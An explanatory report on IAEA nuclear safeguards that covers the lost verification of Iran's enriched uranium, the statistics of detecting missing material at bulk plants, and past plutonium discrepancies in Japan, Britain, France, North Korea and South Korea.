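Inspectors need access to meet a detection deadline, and in June 2025 they lost access to Iran's stock of high-enriched uranium. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

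It estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. Taking all of it as 60%:

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 SQ

The starting figure is only slightly uncertain. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the remaining 8 kilograms contain under 5 kilograms of uranium-235, about a fifth of one SQ. But the IAEA has no later measurement, and without a new physical inventory it cannot calculate material unaccounted for (MUF).

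Uranium hexafluoride at this enrichment belongs in the second row of the table, with a conversion time of 1–3 weeks and a deadline of one month. In a letter dated 30 July 2025, 47 days after the attacks began, the IAEA told Iran that verification was overdue. By 5 December 2026, the stock had gone unverified for 540 days, more than 25 times the three-week maximum conversion time.

The real conversion time could be longer. The table treats all uranium enriched to 20% or above alike, but a weapon-maker would probably want to enrich Iran's material further, to about 90%. The strikes also destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been running, according to Murphy's 2026 Reuters report, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The assumption that all the necessary plants exist may therefore be wrong for Iran, but inspectors cannot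 confirm that either.

Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025. Inspectors returned to several undamaged facilities that autumn but did not get into the bombed ones, and on 20 November Iran declared the agreement terminated. In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and asked to verify the material there. Iran maintained that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards unworkable. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA halted its inspections a second time.

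The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) states that the agency can give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency has also lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of measurements, seals and surveillance that lets inspectors rely on an earlier check instead of measuring everything again. When inspectors return, they will have to re-establish the inventory from Iran's reports and their own measurements.

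None of this shows that Iran has diverted the uranium. In February 2026 ThePrint carried a Reuters report that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of the stock was intact. But that belief is not verification, and the IAEA had warned Iran in January that without reports and access it could not conclude that no uranium had been diverted.

Little has changed since. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the Board in September, said that Iran had allowed no inspections at any nuclear facility during the latest reporting period. Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant later that month. In its November report, the IAEA called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern" and offered to resume work at short notice, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under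 threat* (2026). Earlier that month, Iran had told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed under the threat of further attack, but that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed.

In this case the IAEA knew within weeks that it had missed its deadline, and told Iran so. A shorter timeliness goal would have made the inspection overdue sooner, but it would not have helped inspectors reach the stock. Governments have since had far longer than the two months assumed in the example above, and still have not restored access.

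The IAEA also knows little about a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks began. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

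## Choosing how much unexplained difference to tolerate

Without a new physical inventory, the IAEA cannot calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) for Iran's enriched uranium. At a working bulk plant, by contrast, every stocktaking produces a MUF, and inspectors need a rule for deciding when it is too large for measurement error to explain. They compare it with sigma-MUF, the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce.

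### Where sigma-MUF comes from

Each of the four terms in the material balance has its own measurement error. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

σ²(MUF) = σ²(PB) + σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + σ²(PE)

The formula adds all the terms, even those for the two quantities the balance subtracts, because an error in the removals makes MUF as uncertain as an equal error in the additions.

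Repeating a measurement reduces some errors but not others. Suppose 300 kilograms of plutonium arrive at a plant in 100 batches of 3 kilograms, and the instrument has a random error of 1%, or 0.03 kilograms a batch. Some readings come out high and others low, so the error in the total is only 0.03 × √100, or 0.3 kilograms. Suppose the instrument's calibration also has an uncertainty of 0.3%. This systematic error shifts every batch the same way, so it contributes 0.9 kilograms of uncertainty to the total. Together the two come to √(0.3² + 0.9²), or 0.95 kilograms. If staff measured every batch four times, the random error would halve, but the combined uncertainty would fall only to 0.91 kilograms.

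Staff can reduce systematic error by measuring standards of known content and correcting for the error they find. Some unknown error always remains, which the IAEA calls residual bias.

For each type of plant, the IAEA publishes the relative uncertainty it expects when an operator closes a material balance:

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
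| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

The IAEA set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation. The fuel plant with the 1.2-kilogram gap took in 300 kilograms of plutonium. One sigma is 0.5% of that, or 1.5 kilograms, so the plant's MUF was 0.8 sigma. About one balance in five would show an apparent loss at least that large even if nothing were missing.

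A plant is easy to safeguard only if the uncertainty in kilograms is small compared with a significant quantity (SQ), and a low percentage does not guarantee that. An enrichment plant that takes in 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year receives about 7,100 kilograms of uranium-235. An uncertainty of 0.2% is then 14 kilograms, less than a fifth of the 75-kilogram SQ. In a waste store holding 100 kilograms of plutonium, the uncertainty is 25 kilograms, or about three SQs of plutonium.

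### Setting the alarm limit

The test starts by assuming that nothing is missing. MUF should then follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of sigma-MUF. Inspectors choose an alarm limit, and if MUF exceeds it, they reject the assumption and investigate.

A test that compares material unaccounted for (MUF) with a limit can raise a false alarm or miss a diversion. The false alarm probability is the chance that MUF exceeds the limit when nobody has taken anything. The detection probability is the chance that MUF exceeds the limit when someone has taken a stated amount, and the chance of missing that diversion is one minus the detection probability. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but increases missed diversions.

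The IAEA's glossary describes limits of two or three sigma and gives 1% as an example of a false alarm probability. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* that the agency's advisory group recommended a false alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 90–95% in the 1970s.

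For a test that looks only for losses, a 5% false alarm probability puts the limit at 1.645 sigma. The chance of detecting a loss of *M* kilograms is then

Φ(*M*/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. A loss exactly as large as the alarm limit has only a 50% chance of detection, because measurement error is as likely to push MUF below the limit as above it. To have a 95% chance, the loss must exceed the limit by another 1.645 sigma. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 sigma.

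### A plant that handles eight tonnes a year

The calculation is least favourable for large reprocessing plants. Take one that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year, with the expected uncertainty of 1%:

Sigma-MUF = 0.01 × 8,000 = 80 kg

Alarm limit = 1.645 × 80 ≈ 132 kg

Smallest reliably detectable loss = 3.29 × 80 ≈ 263 kg ≈ 33 SQ

If a state took a single SQ, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if it took nothing. The annual test at this plant is therefore nearly useless against the diversion it is supposed to catch.

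Changing the false alarm probability helps less than one might expect:

| False alarm probability | Alarm limit (kg) | Chance of detecting a 160 kg loss | Loss with a 95% chance of detection (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 | 88% | 199 |
| 5% | 132 | 64% | 263 |
| 1% | 186 | 37% | 318 |
| 0.1% | 247 | 14% | 379 |

Lyman argued in 2005 that a 5% false-alarm rate was too cautious. He wrote that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people accepted occasional false alarms at airports in exchange for better security, and that safeguards should do the same. But accepting four times as many false alarms at this plant would lower the reliably detectable loss by only about a quarter, to 25 SQs. The airport comparison also overlooks the disruption an alarm causes. A passenger loses a few minutes, but a plutonium plant may have to stop work while staff clean out the equipment and measure what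 they find.

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if diversion is rare. Suppose one balance in a hundred hides a 263-kilogram theft. If the test raises an alarm for 5% of the balances without a theft and 95% of those with one, inspectors would see about five false alarms for every real one. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it is poor evidence for an accusation on its own.

To detect 8 kilograms on the same terms, sigma-MUF would have to be no more than 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kilograms. The operator could achieve this by reducing the uncertainty of the annual balance from 1% to 0.03%, or by keeping the 1% and closing a balance after every 243 kilograms of plutonium, which at this plant means every eleven days. A small plant that handles 243 kilograms a year would meet the goal with one annual balance at 1% uncertainty.

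### Miller's argument

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used figures of this kind to argue that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at large plutonium plants. His example was Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant that Japan was planning to build. According to Lyman, Miller calculated that with annual stocktaking and a 1% uncertainty, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be 246 kilograms, more than 30 SQs. This is slightly lower than 263 kilograms because it corresponds to a plant handling about 7.5 tonnes a year.

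The arithmetic was not in dispute, since the IAEA had used the same formula. It called 3.29 sigma the "expected accountancy capability", and for a time it judged large plants by a relaxed standard based on this figure instead of by the SQ. The IAEA dropped the relaxed standard from its revised criteria of 1991, which did not make any measurement more accurate. Some observers saw the removal as a move to stricter rules, but Lyman thought it could equally be a way of concealing an embarrassing number.

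To conclude that safeguards fail at such plants, one must also assume that inspectors should meet the detection goals by accounting. Miller treated the goals as a test of whether safeguards work, partly because he wanted national accounting systems strict enough to deter theft by insiders. A defender of the safeguards can accept this and still object that inspectors have other ways of noticing a theft.

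Lyman reads too much into the 246 kilograms when he explains it as the amount a state would have to divert before anyone could be 95% certain that a diversion had occurred. He confuses the size of the theft with the size of the MUF that raises an alarm. A MUF of half that amount, 123 kilograms, would raise an alarm, and a theft of 123 kilograms would have an even chance of setting it off. Cochran also overstates the case when he writes that a state with a large plant could divert one SQ in about a month without detection. With a monthly balance and a 1% uncertainty, the 8,000-kilogram plant would have a sigma-MUF of 6.7 kilograms, and inspectors would have about a one-in-three chance of catching an 8-kilogram theft. With only an annual balance, the chance drops to 6%, and Cochran is close to right.

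The main official reply came from LASCAR, a forum on large reprocessing plants that Japan funded through the IAEA. Its members were the IAEA, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate (Euratom), France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. After four years of meetings, the forum concluded in 1992 that a wide range of techniques was available for safeguarding such plants effectively, as Kurihara reports in *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*. The members knew the plants better than any outside critic, but several of them also had a stake in building or running them. Their conclusion is compatible with Miller's figure, which concerned only annual accounting, and the important question is how far the other techniques reduce that figure.

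### Better measurements and more frequent balances

Miller named three improvements that could change his conclusion. The first was a smaller measurement error in the part of the plant where the plutonium is in solution. Lyman's best evidence against progress was that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing was still 1% in 2001, and the 2022 glossary gives the same figure. This is weak evidence, because the IAEA has kept the whole set of values since the 1970s. These values show what the agency expects of an ordinary plant and may lag behind the best modern one. The engineers who planned Thorp, a large British reprocessing plant, aimed for an annual sigma-MUF of about 6.7 kilograms after staff had washed out the equipment. If they had achieved this in routine operation, the reliably detectable loss would have been about 22 kilograms, which is far less than 263 kilograms but still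 almost three SQs.

Miller also wanted better measurements of the plutonium that leaves with the waste, in sludge and in the chopped-up metal tubes that held the fuel. Newer neutron-counting instruments improved measurements for some drums. According to Lyman, they work best on pure material of known composition and help little with dirty, uneven waste. Better instruments therefore reduce the stated percentage error for clean material, but the waste is still the worst-measured part of the plant, and the total error still grows with throughput.

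His remaining proposal was to calculate a material balance every week, so that each balance would cover less throughput. The 8,000-kilogram plant would process about 154 kilograms in a week. If the uncertainty stayed at 1%, sigma-MUF would be 1.5 kilograms and inspectors could reliably detect an abrupt loss of about 5 kilograms, well below one SQ. But Lyman estimates that a full stocktaking takes about a week, because it involves running down the process, cleaning equipment, measuring everything and resolving the discrepancies. Even one stocktaking for every 243 kilograms processed would take up 33 weeks of the year.

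Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdowns. The operator keeps a running record of what is in each tank and piece of equipment, measuring what it can and estimating the rest from models. It gives the IAEA the data almost immediately, so inspectors can close a balance every week or even every day while the plant runs. Hakkila, Markin and Mullen, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, listed this method as one way to meet the IAEA's timeliness goals at large plants.

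Taking inventory while the plant is running removes the need to stop it, but makes the inventory harder to measure. The calculation that gave 243 kilograms per balance treated all the error as a percentage of throughput. The opening and closing inventories also have errors, which do not shrink when the balance period is shortened. At Thorp, nearly 600 kilograms of plutonium could be in process at once. If staff can measure 600 kilograms to within 1%, each inventory is uncertain by 6 kilograms, and the difference between two of them by 6 × √2, or about 8.5. The smallest loss they could reliably detect over a single day would then be 28 kilograms, even if hardly any plutonium had moved. To reduce that to 8 kilograms, they would have to measure each inventory to within 0.3% and make no other errors.

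Researchers at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in West Germany reached a similar result in 1985. They estimated that near-real-time accountancy at a plant of Rokkasho's size could detect an abrupt loss of about 17 kilograms and a protracted loss of about 24 kilograms. Some safeguards experts thought it could detect an abrupt loss of 8 kilograms. Either figure would be a large improvement on annual accounting.

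The method also depends on the operator's data, which people have to check. *IAEA verification of materials accounting in commercial reprocessing plants* anticipated that bigger plants with near-real-time accountancy would require faster verification and perhaps inspectors on site continuously. Such a system also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the figures. Thorp's owner described its system as fully operational in 2001, yet a large leak there later went unnoticed for about eight months.

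### Seals, cameras and the approach at Rokkasho

Seals and cameras do not depend on throughput. They show whether someone has opened a container or moved something through a doorway, and an inspector can interpret a broken seal without knowing sigma-MUF. In a reprocessing plant, thick shielding also helps, because plutonium can leave only through certain openings. Early in the process, the solution is so dilute that someone would have to remove about 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive liquid to get 8 kilograms of plutonium. Near the end, after the plant has concentrated the solution, 30 to 40 litres would contain that much.

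But the shielding of a large plant has more than a thousand openings for pipes, cables and instruments, and inspectors cannot enter many areas once the plant is running. They have to check the pipework against the design during construction and then look for changes. Cameras also cannot measure how much plutonium is in a pipe, so they cannot help explain a large MUF.

A bigger difficulty is combining the two kinds of evidence. Suppose cameras, seals and design checks together have an 80% chance of revealing the theft of one SQ, and the annual balance has a 6% chance. If the two are independent, the combined probability is 1 − (0.20 × 0.94), or 81%. Almost all of that comes from the cameras, seals and design checks. Inspectors can calculate the 6% from measurement data, but the 80% would be largely a judgement about which routes a thief might use, and if a state found a route nobody had thought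 of, only the 6% would apply.

The IAEA and Japan designed the safeguards at Rokkasho with all these methods in mind. The safeguards include near-real-time accountancy, instruments that follow the solution from tank to tank, checks of the plant's design, and an on-site laboratory. The laboratory addresses a delay that better accounting cannot fix. Preparing samples, shipping them to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and analysing them could take up to three months.

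Lyman regarded the system as the state of the art but doubted that it would meet the detection goals. The IAEA saves money by sharing the laboratory with the operator, but this makes tampering a concern. The system's designers attributed their success to full cooperation between the agency, the state and the company, and Lyman asked what would happen in a country that did not cooperate. His question is a serious objection to copying the approach elsewhere, though not to using it in Japan. He also noted that he had seen no claim in any report that the system could meet the goals. The absence of that claim doesn't prove much, but the designers had every reason to make it if they could.

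Nobody has yet tried the system in commercial operation. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported in May that the operator had postponed completion 27 times. The deadline was then the end of March 2027, and the local governor expected to see it missed as well. The operator's latest production plan, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), has the plant extracting its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of the 2027 financial year and 3.2 tonnes a year by 2030. At its full design capacity it would separate 6.6 tonnes a year, according to Takubo and von Hippel (2023), in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*. With a 1% uncertainty and a single balance for each amount, accounting alone would give these results:

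| Plutonium separated | Sigma-MUF (kg) | Smallest reliably detectable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 t | 6 | 20 kg (2.5 SQ) |
| 3.2 t | 32 | 105 kg (13 SQ) |
| 6.6 t | 66 | 217 kg (27 SQ) |

On these assumptions, the detectable loss would exceed the goal of 8 kilograms even in the first few months of operation. The extra measures at Rokkasho have to make up the difference, which will grow from about 12 kilograms for the first plutonium to about 209 kilograms at full capacity.

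### Small losses that add up

More frequent balances help most against an abrupt diversion. A state could instead take 154 grams a week and have 8 kilograms after a year. With a weekly sigma-MUF of 1.5 kilograms, each theft is about a tenth of a sigma, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

Inspectors therefore also add up the MUFs from successive periods. In this cumulative MUF, the small thefts accumulate while random errors partly cancel. But the intermediate inventories also cancel, because each one closes one period and opens the next, so it enters the sum once with a minus sign and once with a plus. The sum is then the first inventory plus all the additions, minus all the removals and the last inventory, which is the same as the annual balance. If the annual balance has a sigma-MUF of 80 kilograms, so does the cumulative MUF, however many weekly balances the operator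 has calculated in between.

How much the weekly balances help against an abrupt theft depends on what kind of error makes up the 80 kilograms. Leaving the inventory errors aside, there are two extreme cases:

| Source of the annual 80 kg | Weekly sigma-MUF (kg) | Reliably detectable in one week (kg) | Reliably detectable over the year (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systematic | 80 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.5 | 5 | 263 |
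| All random | 80 ÷ √52 ≈ 11 | 36 | 263 |

The calculation that gave 243 kilograms per balance relied on the unstated assumption that the first case holds. Real plants have both kinds of error, so the benefit for abrupt losses lies between the benefits in the two cases. There is no benefit for losses spread over the year.

Inspectors can reduce the systematic error in material unaccounted for (MUF) by recording MUF over a long period when they are sure nobody is taking material, then subtracting the usual value. This makes the later test more sensitive, but it gives the operator a reason to interfere with the baseline. A state could make large swings look normal by secretly adding and removing material while the baseline is being recorded.

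A cumulative total at the end of the year also comes too late for a one-month timeliness goal. Sequential tests look at the running record after every balance instead. One of the best known, Page's test, keeps a score *S* that rises when MUF is higher than a small allowance *k* and never drops below zero:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + MUF − *k*)

Inspectors raise an alarm when the score *S* passes a limit *h*. Because *S* cannot fall below zero, a long run of apparent gains early in the year does not hide a later loss.

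If the weekly sigma-MUF is 1.5 kilograms and errors are independent, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every fifteen years for a cumulative-sum test with an allowance of 0.5 kilograms and a limit of 10 kilograms. If a state begins to take 1 kilogram a week, the test raises an alarm after 19 weeks on average. Testing each week's MUF separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about two years. Even with the cumulative test, the state would have 19 kilograms by the average alarm, more than two SQs.

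The same settings work poorly against an abrupt theft. If someone takes 8 kilograms in one week, the separate weekly test has about a 99% chance of catching it at once, whereas the score in Page's test would typically rise by 7.5 and stay below the limit. Inspectors can run several tests side by side, but each one adds false alarms, so they have to set all the limits higher.

### When the state knows the test

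All these detection probabilities assume a particular pattern of theft, but a state that knows the test can choose a pattern that is harder to detect. It can also choose where to hide the loss. The IAEA distinguishes two main methods. In "diversion into MUF", the state takes the material, keeps accurate records and hopes that sigma-MUF is large enough for the loss to pass as measurement error. In "diversion into D", it falsifies the records so that MUF looks normal, and inspectors can discover the theft only by taking their own measurements of the containers. D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors' figures, projected from a sample to the whole stock. Subtracting D from MUF gives the inspectors' own estimate of what is missing, which can reveal a theft hidden by either method or split between them. This estimate has a larger error than the operator's MUF if the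 inspectors' instruments are less accurate.

*Compliance Quantified*, a 1996 book by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, analyzes this kind of contest mathematically. In one version, a state wants to remove a fixed amount of material over several balance periods and can divide it among them however it likes. Each side knows the other's options. Among tests with a fixed false alarm probability, the inspectors choose the one that guarantees the highest detection probability whatever the state does.

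The solution is to test cumulative MUF at the end of the year. Thefts affect that sum only through their total, so the state gains nothing by spreading them differently over the year. No other test can guarantee a higher chance of detection, because cumulative MUF is the best possible test when the state takes most in the periods whose errors contribute most to the uncertainty of the annual total. A test that does better against some other pattern of theft will do no better against this one, and usually worse.

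For the 8,000-kilogram plant, the guaranteed chance of detecting the loss of one SQ within the year is therefore still 6%, even with perfect knowledge of fifty weekly balances. Frequent balances can speed up detection and catch a state that is in a hurry, but they cannot raise the guaranteed chance against a patient state that knows the rules. This result assumes that detection in December is no worse than detection in January. If earlier detection is better, inspectors have to give up some of the guaranteed probability to get it, and how much depends on the damage a delay would do.

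Game theory also changes what counts as an adequate detection probability, because the state can decide not to divert at all. Suppose an undetected theft is worth *d* to the state, detection costs it *b*, and the chance of detection is *p*. Diversion does not pay if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *d*

With a 95% chance of detection, even a mild penalty is enough to deter cheating. With a 6% chance, the penalty must be about 15 times the prize. This assumes that an investigation after an alarm always clears an innocent state. If governments punished on the alarm alone, an honest state would also face a 5% chance of punishment. Cheating would then raise the risk of punishment by only about one percentage point, and the penalty would have to be about 84 times the prize.

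## What happened when nuclear material was missing

Governments did not treat the significant quantity (SQ) as a legal limit. In the early 1990s they responded more strongly to a gap of a hundredth of an SQ than to a gap of nine SQs. In 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee its work, reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in a dispute that had started with about 90 grams of plutonium. A year later some 70 kilograms turned out to be stuck inside a Japanese fuel plant, and the IAEA announced that none of it was missing.

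### Seventy kilograms of dust

The Japanese plant in the village of Tokai mixes plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make reactor fuel. Soon after it opened in 1988, operators noticed plutonium sticking inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets along the production line. PNC, the state-funded company that ran the plant, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on an instrument to measure this residue without taking the cabinets apart. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the residue had reached about 69 kilograms, nearly nine SQs, by 1994, and puts the overall measurement uncertainty at about 15%.

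If that is one standard deviation, it comes to 10.4 kilograms, and the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect was 3.29 times as much, about 34 kilograms. The *Mainichi* newspaper gave a lower figure of 5–10% for the instrument's error. Even at 5%, the smallest detectable loss would have been about 11 kilograms. So from the measurements alone, the IAEA could not tell a plant with 69 kilograms of dust from one with 61 kilograms of dust and 8 kilograms missing, enough for a bomb.

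The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the cabinets open, take out the plutonium and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted, and the dispute went on until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons, made the figure public in May 1994. Japanese officials then confirmed it. The anti-nuclear news service WISE (1994) quoted a PNC spokesman as saying, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line."

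Whether the plutonium was ever "unaccounted for" depends partly on bookkeeping. The IAEA said in a press release on 25 May that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing, and the British government passed this message on to Parliament (Hansard, 1994). Kuperman and colleagues count all 69 kilograms as material unaccounted for (MUF). MUF can be close to zero if the operator includes its estimate of the residue in the physical inventory, and is 69 kilograms if it enters nothing, but the estimate is no more accurate either way.

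PNC eventually shut the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out the old glove boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996, two and a half years after the disclosure, it announced that the gap was below 10 kilograms. The timeliness goal for this material was one month. The clean-out confirmed the innocent explanation for about six-sevenths of the plutonium, but the remainder was still more than one SQ. The Board made no finding against Japan.

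### The 206-kilogram shortfall

Tokai also has a reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant's plutonium had come up 206 kilograms short since 1977, or almost 26 SQs (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The science ministry, MEXT, published its explanation on 1 April in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a paper on improvements to the plant's accounting.

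The 206 kilograms was a "shipper/receiver difference" (the gap between what one site reports sending and what the next measures on arrival), not MUF. Power stations cannot weigh the plutonium in their spent fuel, so they calculate it with a computer model of the reactor. The reprocessing plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it and measures the plutonium in an input tank. Over 25 years, the measurements added up to 206 kilograms less than the calculations.

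A working group of the ministry, the IAEA and the operator traced most of the gap. The largest part, 106 kilograms, never passed through the input tank. It was in undissolved residue that workers washed out of the filters, which went by a separate route to the tanks for high-level liquid waste. Another 29 kilograms had decayed before anyone measured it. Plutonium-241 turns into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and the accounts did not allow for this until 1994. A further 12 kilograms was stuck to the chopped-up metal tubes that had held the fuel.

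206 − 106 − 29 − 12 = 59 kg ≈ 7.4 SQ

The ministry considered the 59-kilogram gap, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, a reasonable result of measurement and calculation errors, and said that the IAEA had confirmed the figures. *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003) reports that the plant had by then extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% at reprocessing plants, so one sigma on that total is 69 kilograms. The revision therefore reduced the gap from three sigma, which would normally raise an alarm, to less than one.

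This is only a rough yardstick, because the 1% is meant for a plant's own balance and the reactor calculations add further errors. But even on this favourable assumption, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be 227 kilograms. A gap of 59 kilograms would be normal at a plant that had lost no material, and unsurprising at one that had lost several SQs.

Kuperman and colleagues asked how Japan could make such precise corrections, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste and metal tubes. MEXT gave partial answers. It had measured the tubes with a new neutron instrument, and it based most of the waste figure on better analysis of what was in the tanks. But it gave no error ranges for the three corrections, and a 10% error in the largest would exceed one SQ.

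The direction of the mistake is better evidence of innocence. The IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 that inspectors would take random samples of the liquid waste, and by 1998 the results disagreed with the operator's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. An operator hiding a theft would want to overstate the plutonium in its waste to account for what was gone, but this one had understated it, which made more plutonium appear to be missing.

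Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. The accounts could not support that confidence on their own, so it must have rested largely on the seals, cameras and inspections. The ministry admitted that the correction had taken too long.

Britain and France have had gaps of a similar size. Both already have nuclear weapons, so a loss there would not have pointed to a new nuclear-armed state. In 2005 an audit of the fuel plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, showed 29.6 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, or 3.7 SQs. The operator insisted that this did not mean anyone had removed it. At Thorp, on the same site, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, or 24 SQs. The company's safeguards staff were the first to notice, when they saw an odd shipper/receiver difference, but finding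 the leak took another month.

At Cadarache in France, the former operator of a closed fuel plant estimated that 8 kilograms of plutonium remained in the glove boxes. Two weeks into the clean-up, workers had collected 22 kilograms, and the French Atomic Energy Commission expected as much as 39. The estimate was therefore as much as 31 kilograms too low, or just under four SQs. Kuperman and colleagues put the underestimate at almost five SQs, but that is the size of the 39-kilogram total. The surplus is worrying because nobody would have noticed if someone had taken the extra plutonium before the clean-up.

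### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory in May 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1% of an SQ, and said it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and the chemical analysis was inconsistent with this otherwise plausible account.

The decay that cost Tokai 29 kilograms works as a clock. Reprocessing strips out the americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none, and it then builds up at a known rate. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about

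2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

This gives 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Material from a single batch should have a single age, but the North Korean samples had several, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also differed in composition from what North Korea presented as the product, so there had to be more waste and more separated plutonium somewhere.

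The IAEA could not tell how much more there was than the 90 grams inspectors could see. It might have been grams or kilograms, and the CIA's estimate of 8 to 9 kilograms was about one SQ. Calling this a small discrepancy that the IAEA treated as grave is therefore misleading, because inspectors were concerned about an unknown amount whose only known limit was what the reactor could have made.

Member states gave the IAEA information about two undeclared sites in North Korea that seemed to hold reprocessing waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which its agreements allowed but which it had never used at an undeclared site. North Korea refused. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

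When the Tokai story broke a year later, North Korea compared its own treatment with Japan's. In the IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), it complained that inspectors were making an issue of a "tiny amount" of declared plutonium while "zealously defending" Japan's. The complaint is self-serving, and much of it consists of hostile press cuttings. But the Nuclear Control Institute had made a similar demand for equal treatment in its letter to the US Secretary of State, which North Korea quoted. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reports that the physicist Jinzaburo Takagi, a Japanese critic of plutonium fuel, thought diversion unlikely in Japan's case but warned that other countries might suspect it if the IAEA could not say exactly where the plutonium was.

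The complaint fails because it compares amounts and ignores whether anyone could check where the material was. At Tokai, everyone knew which cabinets held the plutonium, and PNC could open them, even though it put this off for years. In the other case, the evidence was at two sites that North Korea would not let inspectors enter, and the state's account of its own past had already proved false. Japan's long resistance weakens the contrast, because until PNC agreed to the clean-out, it too was withholding the one measurement that could settle the matter.

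### South Korea's experiments

In August 2004, six months after its additional protocol took effect, South Korea told the IAEA about experiments it should have declared years before. In 1982, scientists in Seoul had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium from irradiated uranium. In 2000, others had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium to an average of about 10% and a peak of 77%. The laser work had used part of a 154-kilogram batch of natural uranium metal from the 1980s, which was also undeclared.

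The plutonium was about one eleven-thousandth of an SQ. The SQ is a poor measure of such a case. In SQs, the metal was the most important item, at 1.5% of one SQ, but a country that has enriched even a tiny amount of uranium to 77% has learned something about making weapons material that it could not learn from a large stock of natural uranium.

The South Korean government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. It disclosed the experiments itself, though environmental samples from the 1990s had already led inspectors to ask about plutonium work. In November 2004 the Board called the failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern, but noted that the quantities had not been significant and that there was no sign the work had continued. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance.

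The small amount does seem to have helped the state in this case, but it did not help Iran. The IAEA had used much the same language about Iran in June 2003, after Iran admitted to importing less than two tonnes of natural uranium compounds in 1991 without declaring them. The director general reported that the quantities were not large, but that the number of failures to report was a matter of concern. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The cases were not equal, though, because Iran had by then admitted to a much longer list of failures, including secret work on centrifuges.

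### Libya's drums and Iran's undeclared sites

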